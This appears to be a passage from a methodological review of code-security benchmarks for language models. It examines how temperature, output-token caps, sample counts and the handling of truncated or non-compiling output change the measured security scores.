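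In the forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a reply confirms that effort `none` had no effect on GPT-5.4 in the Chat Completions API once the request included an output-token cap. The model used the whole allowance for thinking and returned an empty answer. The same request through OpenAI's newer Responses API returned normal text with no thinking tokens. This is a single bug report, but it involves the combination of settings that an evaluator needs to run the model at temperature zero with a cap.

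OpenAI's models also have a verbosity setting, which defaults to medium on GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the model writes longer code with explanations inside it at medium and high, and shorter code with little commentary at low. A lower setting can therefore help more programs fit within a tight output-token limit. On Claude Opus 5, lowering the effort setting reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible response, which is longer by default than on earlier Opus models, according to Anthropic. Anthropic recommends asking for a short answer in the prompt.

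A provider can change the model behind a name, and the default settings along with it. OpenAI's name `chat-latest` points to the current ChatGPT model, which the company released or updated five times between May and early October 2026. Two evaluations that used this name a few weeks apart may have tested different models, each with its own defaults.

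## Settings used in published code-security benchmarks

Researchers have no standard settings for testing the security of generated code. They have run models at temperatures from 0 to 1, generated from one to 100 programs per task, and usually not reported the output-token cap. Some also ran different models at different temperatures within one benchmark, so even scores in the same results table may not be comparable.

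The table below covers seven evaluations. The oldest is *CyberSecEval*, which Bhatt and colleagues released in December 2023. *VulnLLMEval* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2024) tested whether models could find and patch 307 real Linux kernel vulnerabilities. *SECCODEPLT* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested secure coding and help with cyberattacks, and in 2025 it added vulnerability detection, patching and newer models.

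The other four date from 2025 and 2026, and all require programs both to work and to resist attack. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 tasks in five programming languages. *BaxBench* (2025) covers complete web backends, with 28 applications in each of 14 frameworks. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MT-Sec, which spreads each request over three turns of a conversation. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecTDD, a system built to study whether models write safer code when they can see security tests.

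"Not stated" means that the paper's description of its set-up gives no value, although an appendix or the benchmark's code may contain one.

| Evaluation | Task | Models | Temperature | Output cap | Samples per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, 2023 | Writing code | Seven from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families | 0.6 with top-p | Not stated | Not stated |
| CyberSecEval, 2023 | Helping with attacks | The same families | Not stated | Not stated | 3 |
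| VulnLLMEval, 2024 | Finding and patching flaws | Ten open models | 0 | Not stated | Not stated |
| SecCodePLT, 2025 version | Writing code, finding flaws | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SecCodePLT, 2025 version | Patching flaws | The same six | Not stated | Not stated | At least 5 |
| CWEval, 2025 | Writing code | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, plus greedy | Not stated | 100 per temperature, 1 greedy |
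| CWEval, 2025 | Writing code | Five other sizes from the same families | 0.8 | Not stated | 100 |
| BaxBench, 2025 | Writing web backends | Eight non-reasoning models | 0.4 | Not stated | 10 |
| BaxBench, 2025 | Writing web backends | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | Not stated | 1 |
| BaxBench, 2025 | Writing web backends | o1 and o3-mini | Fixed by OpenAI | Not stated | 1 |
| MT-Sec, 2025 | Writing code over three turns | Non-reasoning models | 0 | Not stated | 1 on BaxBench tasks |
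| MT-Sec, 2025 | Writing code over three turns | Reasoning models | 0.7, or the default where fixed | Not stated; thinking at "low" or 4,000 tokens | 1 on BaxBench tasks |
| SecTDD, 2026 | Writing code, CWEval tasks | Three Qwen models, no thinking | 0.2 | 2,048 | 5 |
| SecTDD, 2026 | Writing code, tasks from two other benchmarks | Three Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no thinking | 0.2 | 3,072 | 5 |

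Only VulnLLMEval used a temperature of zero for every model. BaxBench and MT-Sec used it for some models, and CWEval added one greedy run to its sampled ones. SecTDD sampled at 0.2 throughout, and BaxBench sampled most of its models at 0.4. None of the seven was designed to test every model at its default temperature, though BaxBench and MT-Sec used the default where a provider did not allow it to be changed.

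Six of the seven benchmarks give a temperature for at least part of the evaluation, but only SecTDD gives an output cap. None of the set-up descriptions includes a truncation rate.

### How researchers chose a temperature

Zibaeirad and Vieira set temperature to zero "to maintain consistency across evaluations". This made decoding consistent, but the models' context windows still differed. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have windows of 8,192 tokens, while Llama 3.1 has one of 131,072. The longest vulnerable piece of code in the benchmark has 3,581 lines, which would take more than 10,000 tokens even at three tokens a line. The models with small windows therefore could not have read all of it, let alone rewritten it.

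Bhatt and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, following the paper that introduced Code Llama. This makes their results easier to compare with Code Llama's published scores, but they also used the same temperature for models from other families.

Peng and colleagues tested smaller models at four temperatures and reported each one's best result. This took 47,600 sampled programs per model, plus 119 greedy ones. They lacked the resources to do the same for larger models, so they ran those only at 0.8. Their tables also list the smaller models' scores at 0.8, and these are the fair ones to compare with the larger models' scores, because taking the best of four temperatures favors the smaller models.

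Papers that propose new ways to generate secure code often tune the temperature too. *DeepGuard* (2026) uses 0.1 by default because its method scored better at that setting than at higher temperatures in a test with a single 8-billion-parameter model. This is reasonable for a tool that will always run at 0.1, but it is a weaker basis for comparing methods, because another method may do best at a different temperature.

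SecCodePLT does not report a temperature, which leaves more doubt about the setting used. Yang, Nie and colleagues sent requests for the open models through Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. If the requests left out the temperature, the results would depend on the defaults set by Together AI for the open models and by OpenAI or Anthropic for the others.

They may have used a temperature above zero in their cyberattack tests, since they made 50 attempts at each stage of an attack and 500 attempts at a complete one. That many attempts would be strange if the model gave nearly the same commands every time. However, an agent's attempts can differ even at temperature zero, and the number of attempts doesn't show whether the temperature was 0.2 or 1.

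### The multi-turn benchmark

MT-Sec is the clearest example of a benchmark that uses different settings for different model families. Rawal and colleagues started with 792 single-turn tasks, 392 from BaxBench and 400 from SecCodePLT. They had GPT-4o turn each task into three conversations of three requests each, and three people checked the conversations.

In an expansion conversation, the user might first ask for a function that runs a shell command, then for support for one argument, and finally for support for any number of arguments. In an editing conversation, the user revises an earlier request, and in a refactoring conversation, the user asks the model to reorganise its code. All three kinds end with the same goal as the original task, so the original tests still apply.

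The researchers tested 32 models and three coding agents. They set temperature to zero for non-reasoning models and to 0.7 for reasoning models, citing advice from the developers of Qwen. Where a provider didn't allow changes to the temperature, as with o1, they kept the default. They also limited thinking to the "low" level where a provider offered levels and to 4,000 tokens where it asked for a number.

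These rules are sensible, but they don't show the temperature at which each model ran. GPT-5 can't have run at 0.7, because its temperature is fixed at 1. The paper also lists `deepseek-reasoner`, DeepSeek's hosted reasoning model, whose API ignored the temperature setting. Even for Qwen3, 0.7 is slightly above the recommended value.

The test dates are also unclear. Rawal and colleagues write that they tested all the commercial models in February 2025, but nine of the versions they list were released later, including GPT-5 in August. Readers would need the actual test dates to work out which default settings applied.

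Several models appear in MT-Sec both with and without thinking. The scores below are the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

| Model | Single turn, no thinking | Single turn, thinking | Multi-turn average, no thinking | Multi-turn average, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.3% | 44.7% | 35.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6% | 22.4% | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8% | 19.4% | 16.1% | 16.4% |
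| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.8% | 11.6% | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.1% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

Rawal and colleagues conclude that models do consistently better with thinking. However, the versions with thinking ran at temperatures above zero and those without ran at zero, so each comparison changes both settings. The higher temperature probably didn't create the gains and more likely hid part of the benefit of thinking, because small models tend to lose accuracy on code as temperature rises. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and some gains are tiny. Qwen3-4B gained 0.6 points on single-turn tasks, where each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

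The top two scores are also too close to rank the models. Claude Opus 4 scored 51.9% on single-turn tasks and GPT-5 scored 51.4%, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The two models had different thinking limits and probably different temperatures, so even a larger gap would be hard to interpret.

The benchmark's main finding, that models score lower on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones, is more reliable because it compares each model with itself under the same rules. GPT-5 fell from 51.4% on single-turn tasks to an average of 39.7% on multi-turn tasks. GPT-4.1, which ran at temperature zero, fell from 44.0% to 35.7%.

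The researchers also checked whether longer input could explain the drop. On the SecCodePLT tasks, o4-mini scored 56.8% with a single request and 58% when two unrelated requests came first, but only 38.7% in expansion conversations. It scored 51.8% when all three requests were combined in one long prompt. The model therefore seems to have trouble building on its earlier answers, and the decoding settings can't explain this difficulty.

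BaxBench sampled the non-reasoning models at temperature 0.4 and ran DeepSeek-R1 at zero, while MT-Sec ran the non-reasoning models at zero and requested 0.7 for R1 through DeepSeek's own API. Zero is well below the range DeepSeek recommends, so BaxBench may have put R1 at a disadvantage. But if BaxBench also used DeepSeek's API, the two benchmarks may have run R1 at the same temperature despite requesting different ones.

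### The missing output caps

Liang and colleagues' study gives the most complete account of its output limits. Each response could have up to 2,048 tokens on CWEval tasks and 3,072 on tasks from SALLM and CodeGuard+, two older sets of security tasks. A model could revise its first attempt at most twice, for a maximum total of 6,144 or 9,216 output tokens. The researchers fixed these limits before each main round of tests so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

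Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with thinking turned off so that their code would fit within the shared output-token limit. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores come from a mode that many users would not choose for difficult code. The temperature of 0.2 is also well below Alibaba's recommendation for Qwen3.6.

Liang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether failed tests help a model repair its code. They tested several feedback methods on the same first programs, so random differences between first attempts can't explain the results. Neither of two methods was better overall: feedback that put security failures first repaired 80 programs and broke none, while sending all the raw error messages repaired 83 and broke three.

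An output-token cap could still affect what counts as a repair. Suppose the first response reaches 2,048 tokens before the program is complete, so the program fails its tests. The model then gets another 2,048 tokens and writes a shorter version that passes. The study would count this as a repair even if the first program's only fault was its length. A truncation rate for the first responses would show how often this could have happened, and other researchers can check using the raw responses that Liang and colleagues released.

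Output-token limits matter more for secure code because it tends to be longer. Among the correct programs in *BaxBench*, those that resisted the benchmark's attacks had 5.9% more tokens on average than those that didn't. The gap was 15.1% for a calculator that takes an expression from the user. The easy solution runs the expression as code in one line, but this lets an attacker run anything. A safe version needs more code to check the input first.

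Suppose an insecure program has 1,950 tokens and the secure version is 5.9% longer, at 2,065. An output limit of 2,048 tokens would cut off only the secure version. The incomplete program would fail in BaxBench, which would lower the model's secure rate.

A low cap could have the opposite effect in CyberSecEval. Its scanner can read incomplete code, so a response cut off just before the dangerous line would pass. Readers can't tell whether truncation skews either benchmark's results without knowing the cap and the truncation rate.

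### The number of programs per task

*BaxBench* sampled ten programs per task from each non-reasoning model (3,920 per model), but only one per task from each reasoning model (392 per model) because of the cost and time. The reasoning models' scores are therefore noisier. The best of them, o3-mini, scored about 35%, with a margin of error of roughly 4.7 points if the tasks were independent. The true margin is probably wider, because each application appears in 14 frameworks and a model may repeat the same mistake across them.

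*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced CodeGuard+, drew 25 programs per prompt from GPT-4 and ten from each open model. These unequal sample sizes don't favour either group on average. Peng and colleagues report func-sec@k at a temperature of 0.8. This metric is the chance that at least one of k programs is both correct and secure, so a larger k can raise the score.

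| Model | func-sec@1 | func-sec@10 | func-sec@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 52.1% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.1% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2% | 53.7% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 48.7% | 60.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scores almost 12 points higher than the smallest Llama model on func-sec@1 but slightly lower on func-sec@50. Reporting only func-sec@10 or func-sec@50 can therefore make a weak model look nearly as safe as a much stronger one.

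High values of k are also less useful for security than for ordinary correctness. A developer with 50 programs can often find one that works by running them. To find one that is also secure, the developer needs tests for the particular vulnerability, and someone who has those tests already knows about the risk. func-sec@1 is therefore closer to what most users will get.

### The same model in different benchmarks

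Several models appear in more than one of these benchmarks, usually at different temperatures.

| Model | One benchmark | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CWEval: 0.8, 100 samples | MT-Sec: 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BaxBench: 0.4, 10 samples | MT-Sec: 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | BaxBench: 0, 1 sample | MT-Sec: 0.7 requested |
| o1 | BaxBench: fixed temperature, effort not stated | MT-Sec: fixed temperature, low effort |
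| Llama 3.1 70B | VulnLLMEval: 0 | CWEval: 0.2 to 0.8, and greedy |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B | MT-Sec: 0 | SecTDD: 0.2, 5 samples |

A model's scores on two benchmarks run at different temperatures don't isolate the effect of temperature, because the tasks differ too. GPT-4o wrote correct and secure code 50.2% of the time in CWEval at temperature 0.8, and 42.7% of the time on MT-Sec's single-turn tasks at temperature zero. But CWEval mostly asks for short, self-contained functions, while about half of MT-Sec's tasks ask for an entire web backend. That difference in difficulty could easily account for the gap or hide a harmful effect of the higher temperature.

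Model rankings are no more comparable across benchmarks than scores are. In BaxBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both produced more correct and secure programs than o1. On MT-Sec's single-turn tasks, which include all of BaxBench's, o1 scored higher (47.4%) than DeepSeek-R1 (44.4%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.7%).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's temperature and the temperature requested for R1 both changed between BaxBench and MT-Sec. MT-Sec also added about 400 tasks from SecCodePLT, for which Rawal and colleagues deliberately picked the longest available programs. They took one sample, whereas BaxBench took ten from Claude, and they described the backends in plain text instead of OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying web services. *BaxBench* had found that OpenAPI raised Claude's score by 3.9 points and o3-mini's by 3.0. MT-Sec used the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while BaxBench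 doesn't give a version date. Any of these changes could have contributed to the new ranking of the models.

The two Qwen2.5-Coder models seem a better pair to compare because their temperatures are close and anyone can download the same weights, but they were tested on very different tasks. Liang and colleagues used 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks, chosen because the researchers could build reliable tests for them, while MT-Sec's single-turn scores cover 792 tasks in six languages. A difference between the scores would therefore show almost nothing about the effect of changing the temperature from 0 to 0.2.

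VulnLLMEval tests Llama 3.1 70B on identifying and fixing vulnerabilities in existing code, while CWEval tests it on writing new code. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other at any temperature.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if they were measured at different temperatures. *CoGate* (2026) proposes a method in which a second model trained on security guides the base model, and tests it on CWEval at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. For six base models, the method's func-sec@10 scores varied by 0.9 to 7.9 points across these temperatures. The best temperature was 0.6 for four of the models and 0.8 for the other two.

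If a new method scores five points higher on CWEval than a published result, the entire gain could come from a different temperature. Readers can rule this out only if the paper reruns the older method at the same temperature and with the same value of k. They also need to check which tasks the paper used, since results reported "on CWEval" may cover only some of them. Liang and colleagues used nine Python tasks out of CWEval's 119 and divided the tests for each into a visible set and a hidden one.

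## How the settings change measured code security

Most security benchmarks run each model at a single temperature, so their scores can't show how temperature affects the results. Five studies varied the temperature while keeping the tasks the same. In one, a model's secure rate more than doubled, while two others found changes of about three points at most. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the studies count broken or unfinished programs.

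### A secure rate that more than doubled

*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect, though its main aim was to find which kinds of fine-tuning lead to safer code. The researchers gave eight open models 81 Python prompts covering 13 types of weakness and generated one program per prompt at each of six temperatures. A program counted as secure if it compiled and the static scanners found nothing wrong with it. The table shows the results for three of the models before fine-tuning.

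| Model | T = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2 16B | 35.80% | 49.38% | 59.26% | 70.37% | 79.01% | 80.17% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 41.98% | 49.38% | 59.26% | 66.67% | 74.07% | 79.01% |
| CodeGen 6B | 27.16% | 33.33% | 39.51% | 43.21% | 44.44% | 41.98% |

All eight models scored higher at temperature 1.0 than at zero, by between 14.8 and 44.4 points. CodeGen2 16B's gain is too large to be explained by chance, because with 81 programs at each temperature, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points.

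The published numbers contain errors. No whole number of programs out of 81 gives 80.17% (65 would give 80.25%). The six scores for CodeGen2 16B average 62.3%, but another table in the paper gives 67.28% for what appear to be the same 486 programs. The difference is about 24 programs, which is too few to remove the effect but enough to make its exact size doubtful.

A bigger problem is that a program can fail this test without being insecure, because code that does not compile also fails. Over all six temperatures, 64 of CodeGen2 16B's 486 programs did not compile. The model produced 36 more secure programs at a temperature of 1.0 than at zero. If most of the 64 came from the lowest temperatures, much of that rise could be because more code compiled. Lee and colleagues write that the effect persists when they control for compilation, but they give no compilation rate for each temperature.

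Repetition loops are one reason to suspect that greedy decoding produced more broken code. The paper doesn't state the output-token cap. Lee and colleagues report that the ratio of distinct words to total words in the output rose from 0.42 at temperature zero to 0.67 at 1.0, and they take this as evidence that sampling finds rarer, safer ways to write the code. But looping text also has few distinct words, so the rise could also mean that the model repeated itself less at the higher temperature.

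It is also unclear how many of the programs worked. In a manual review of 200 outputs generated at a temperature of 1.0, 94.5% kept their intended function, which is surprisingly high for these models. On HumanEval, which checks programs by running tests, CodeGen2 16B passed only 19.9% of tasks with one program per task. But the HumanEval tasks are different and that run used a temperature of 0.2, so the result can't show how many programs worked at 1.0.

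### When function falls too

Siddiq, Santos and colleagues (2023) covered the same temperatures in an older experiment, reported in *Generate and Pray*. They introduced SALLM, a set of 100 Python prompts, each with a functional test and a security test. They generated ten programs per prompt with five models and scanned the code with CodeQL in addition to running the tests.

Most models could generate up to 256 new tokens, because the example insecure solutions averaged 54 tokens and never exceeded 245. A secure version of the longest example could therefore be only 11 tokens longer. The limit was 512 tokens for the two GPT models because they also write explanations. The table compares each model's results at its lowest temperature with its results at a temperature of 1.0. The lowest temperature was 0.2 for CodeGen2.5-7B and StarCoder and zero for the others.

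| Model | pass@1, lowest T | pass@1, T = 1.0 | Flagged by CodeQL, lowest T | Flagged by CodeQL, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 16.7% | 46.4% | 31.5% |
| StarCoder | 8.0% | 5.5% | 19.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.0% | 35.8% | 51.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

Raising the temperature made every model look safer but also reduced the number of working programs each one wrote. CodeGen2.5-7B is the most useful case because Lee and colleagues later tested a model of the same name and size. In their study, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the model's secure rate from 45.7% to 76.5%. In SALLM, the same change reduced the share of CodeGen2.5-7B's programs that CodeQL flagged by 15 points and the share that worked by 21 points. The two studies used different prompts, so this doesn't prove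 that the programs in Lee and colleagues' study were broken, but it is a good reason to run functional tests before recommending a temperature of 1.0.

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that StarCoder generated more secure code than the other four models. But StarCoder also had by far the lowest pass@1, never above 9.2%. This may help explain the security result, because a program that does very little has few places for a scanner to find a flaw.

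One row of their results shows that a security score can be misleading without a functional one. In the security tests, the share of GPT-4's programs found vulnerable fell from 49.7% at a temperature of 0.6 to 16.8% at 0.8, then rose to 47.8% at 1.0. The setting with the best security score also had the worst pass@1, which fell from 44.5% to 20.7% before recovering to 42.1%. CodeQL, which doesn't need to run the code, flagged almost the same share of programs at all three temperatures. Something probably stopped many of the programs from running at 0.8, which would have kept them from failing the security tests.

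### Newer models and smaller effects

Temperature mattered much less in a test that the security consultancy IOActive published in May 2026. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, ran 20 models at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and included open models such as StarCoder2 and CodeLlama 34B. Automated detectors gave each program two points if it was secure, one if partly protected and none if vulnerable.

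The gap between a model's security scores at its best and worst temperatures was 0.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.1 for Qwen 3 Coder, and averaged about 1.6 across the 20 models. Flood nevertheless calls temperature "a significant security parameter" and lists the best temperature for each model. That list is hard to trust because its scores don't match those in the main temperature table (StarCoder2's best is 70.92% in one and 65% in the other), and the report gives the maximum effect as 3.19, 3.2 and 3.4 points in different places.

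Repeated runs are a better way to judge these differences. When Flood ran each of the same 20 models five times at a temperature of 1.0, a model's best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average. Those scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the repeats used about 100 tests. Even if the temperature comparison used all 730 of the study's prompts, the best and worst of five such runs would typically differ by about 2.3 points by chance alone. This is more than the average gap between temperatures, so the data can't show which temperature is best for any one model.

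Temperature may still have a small general effect. Seventeen of the 20 models scored higher at temperature 1.0 than at zero, and the average rose from 58.0% to 58.6%. The study did not test whether the programs worked, so a slight increase in broken programs could explain a rise this small.

### Detection and penetration testing

The comparison of temperatures 0.2 and zero for vulnerability detection comes from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* by Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), who built the SecLLMHolmes benchmark. They used six different prompts to ask about each of two vulnerable programs and their patched versions, and repeated every request ten times. At 0.2, all five models in their main comparison gave inconsistent verdicts on at least one repeated request. At zero, three were fully consistent, but GPT-4 and Google's chat-bison were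 not.

Temperature zero made the verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. With one of the prompts at temperature 0.2, CodeLlama-34B identified a vulnerable program as vulnerable in five of ten attempts and its patched version as safe in seven. At temperature zero, it called both programs safe in all ten attempts.

Ullah and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 on harder programs, using a single prompt. On one program, GPT-3.5 gave no correct answers out of ten at temperature 0 and eight at 1.0, while Google's codechat-bison dropped from ten to four. GPT-4 was right every time at every temperature. Sampling helps when the greedy verdict is wrong and hurts when it is right, so a handful of programs is too few to establish which temperature is generally better for detection.

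Averages over many tasks and models are much steadier. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) divided penetration testing into stages and tested nine models on 346 tasks. They compared three temperatures, averaging the 0-to-1 scores over the models.

| Stage | T = 0.2 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Removing those that don't apply | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
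| Choosing what to attack next | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Writing an exploit that runs | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Repairing a failed exploit | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Temperature hardly changed the averages. Yang and colleagues report a largest difference of 0.02, but it is 0.03 for exploits that run. The averages could hide opposite changes in individual models, as they would have for the two models on the hard program. The temperature setting had no effect on DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine models. Yang and colleagues didn't test temperature zero, so their results apply only to the range from 0.2 to 1.0.

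### Why the results differ

The five studies differ in their tasks, models and temperatures, but also in what they do with output that they can't score normally.

| Study | Task | Temperatures | Broken code or unclear answers | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Writing code | 0 to 1 | Code that doesn't compile counts as a failure | 44.4 points |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Writing code | 0 to 1 | Removed if it doesn't compile after repair | 14.9 points (CodeQL) |
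| Flood | Writing code | 0 to 1 | Not stated | 3.1 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Penetration testing | 0.2 to 1 | Scored separately, as exploits that run | 0.03 |
| Ullah and colleagues | Finding flaws | 0 to 1 | Kept as a third verdict | All ten answers on one program |

Model age partly explains why the effects differ between studies. The two studies that found large effects on written code used mostly small models from 2023 or earlier, which are also more sensitive to temperature on ordinary coding tasks. But age can't be the whole reason, because Flood tested a CodeLlama model and found a range of only 2.5 points, while a smaller CodeLlama model gained 37 points in the study by Lee and colleagues.

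The scoring method could produce the rest. If greedy decoding leaves many programs unfinished, a rule that counts them as failures will show security improving as the temperature rises. If sampling at 1.0 breaks many programs, a rule that checks only for known flaws will also show security improving. Under either rule, scores can rise with temperature even when the model is no more likely to write safe, working code.

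### How a cut-off program can look secure

An output-token cap creates the same difficulty, because a scanner can't flag code that the model never wrote. Suppose the task is to compress a file whose name comes from a user:

```python
import os

def compress(path):
    command = "gzip " + path
    os.system(command)
```

This code is open to command injection. A user who enters `notes.txt; rm -r backup` makes the program compress one file and then delete a folder. If the cap cuts off the last line of the response, it removes the dangerous call. The remaining code is valid Python, so it passes both a compilation check and the scan, but it doesn't compress anything.

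Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Of these, 60 are complete and secure, 20 are complete and vulnerable, and the output-token limit cuts off the other 20, in which the scanner finds no flaw. The model's secure rate depends on how the evaluator counts the 20 incomplete programs.

| Treatment of truncated programs | Calculation | Secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as secure | (60 + 20) / 100 | 80% |
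| Excluded | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Counted as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |

If the evaluator now lowers the cap and ten of the vulnerable programs lose their final lines, the sample contains 60 secure programs, ten vulnerable ones and 30 truncated ones. The secure rate rises to 90% under the first rule and 86% under the rule that excludes truncated programs, although the model is no safer. The rate stays at 60% if truncated programs count as failures.

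CyberSecEval counts truncated code as secure unless the flaw comes before the cut. Lee and colleagues report both of the other rates, counting a program as valid if it compiles. Their results show that the choice of rate can reverse a ranking. In the table below, the figures for the 80% rule are recalculated from their counts, and all the figures combine the six temperatures.

| Treatment of code that doesn't compile | CodeGen2 1B | CodeGen2 16B |
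|---|---|---|
| Counted as secure | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Excluded | 89.7% | 77.5% |
| Counted as a failure | 53.5% | 67.3% |

The smaller model looks 12 to 13 points safer than the larger one under two of the rules and 14 points less safe under the other. Its code compiled 60% of the time, compared with 87% for the larger model.

SALLM has a similar gap between its two measures of security. At temperature zero, CodeQL flagged 38% of CodeGen-2B's programs, so 62% counted as secure. The security tests found 50% vulnerable and 23% secure. The other 27% were neither, most likely because they didn't run well enough to test. CodeQL alone would have counted many of those programs as secure.

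In penetration testing, an output-token cap usually makes a model look weaker, because an incomplete exploit does nothing. Yang and colleagues let most models write up to their maximum length but capped Claude 3.7 at 1,024 tokens. Claude had the lowest share of Python exploit scripts that ran (0.50) and the highest share of one-line commands that ran (0.90). We would expect this pattern if the cap cut off longer scripts, but the paper doesn't report truncation rates, so the low script score could have another cause.

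### Secure code that does nothing

A model can finish its response and still produce an empty program. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-evaluated four published methods for making generated code safer. The original evaluations had mostly measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, so they did not show whether the secure programs worked.

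Dai and colleagues measured security and correctness on the same programs, using two benchmarks with more than 1,000 tasks each. They combined three static scanners with two language models as judges because CodeQL alone missed more than 20% of the vulnerabilities. The methods for making generated code more secure often made it less functional, and many reduced the underlying model's ability to write programs that were both secure and correct. Some deleted the vulnerable lines or produced "garbage code" unrelated to the task.

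In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had to write a program that writes files containing random numbers. Its original program passed all the functional tests but let an attacker choose a path outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, a method that steers decoding towards secure code, the model wrote only the imports and the function's header. That program passes every security test. A scanner can't distinguish it from a response that the output cap cut off after the header.

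CWEval's joint score for function and security avoids this problem, because truncated, empty and irrelevant programs fail. In the example with 100 programs, if 48 of the 60 complete and secure ones also perform the required task, the joint score is 48%. Deleting code, including by lowering the cap, can raise this score only if it happens to remove insecure code that the program didn't need.

A joint score can't separate a model's security from its ability to write working code. Out of 100 tasks, one model might write 50 working programs, all of them secure, while another writes 80 working programs, of which 50 are secure. Both score 50%, but 30 of the second model's working programs are vulnerable, and a developer who tested only whether the code runs would accept them. Readers need the functional score as well as the joint one to see this difference.

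Dai and colleagues consider an all-or-nothing functional test too strict, since a developer can often fix a program that nearly works. Their alternative, SAFE@k, averages the following score over k programs:

score = s × (e^q − 1) / (e − 1)

Here s is 1 if the program has no detected vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and q is the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0.38 if it passes half of them. An empty function that fails every test scores 0, even if it is secure. Truncated code that passes some of the tests can earn partial credit, which it could not under CWEval's rule.

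### Missing verdicts in vulnerability detection

When a model is tested on finding flaws, the harness has to extract a verdict instead of a program. A low output-token limit can cut off the response before the verdict, especially if the model explains its reasoning first. Some complete responses also lack a clear verdict. Ullah and colleagues used GPT-4 to read each response and label it "yes", "no" or "n/a", because some models declined to give a definite answer.

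A simpler scorer might search for "yes" and treat everything else as "not vulnerable". Suppose a benchmark has 100 vulnerable programs and 100 safe ones. With enough tokens, a model flags 80 of the vulnerable programs and 40 of the safe ones. Its recall, the share of vulnerable programs it finds, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, is 80/120, or 67%. Now suppose a low token limit cuts off a quarter of the responses in every group before the verdict.

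| Treatment of missing verdicts | Recall | Precision | Safe programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts missing | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| Counted as "not vulnerable" | 60% | 67% | 30% |
| Excluded | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| Counted as wrong | 60% | 52% | 55% |

Counting missing verdicts as "not vulnerable" reduces both false alarms and flaws found, which makes the model look more cautious. A reader would probably attribute the change to the model's judgement, although the model would have given the same verdicts as before if the output-token limit had been higher. Excluding the missing verdicts leaves the scores unchanged here only because the limit affected all the groups equally.

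In practice, a model might need more tokens to trace a real flaw than to raise a false alarm. If the cap removed 40 of the 80 correct alarms but only 10 of the 40 false ones, and the scorer counted all 50 as "not vulnerable", recall would fall to 40% and precision to 57%.

The error of counting unfinished responses as "safe" is easiest to miss when most of the code is safe. If only 5% of the programs in a benchmark are vulnerable, a model whose every response ends before the verdict would have an accuracy of 95%, though its recall of zero would reveal the problem. A scorer that searches the whole response for the word "vulnerable" can instead count an unfinished answer as "vulnerable" because it contains a phrase like "to decide whether this is vulnerable".

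### Vulnerabilities that appear only sometimes

If a model writes a flaw in 2% of its sampled programs for a prompt, a test with one greedy answer will measure the rate as either 0 or 100%. Sampling can estimate the rate, but rare flaws require many samples. If ten sampled programs are all clean, the flaw could still appear in up to 26% of programs, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 clean programs.

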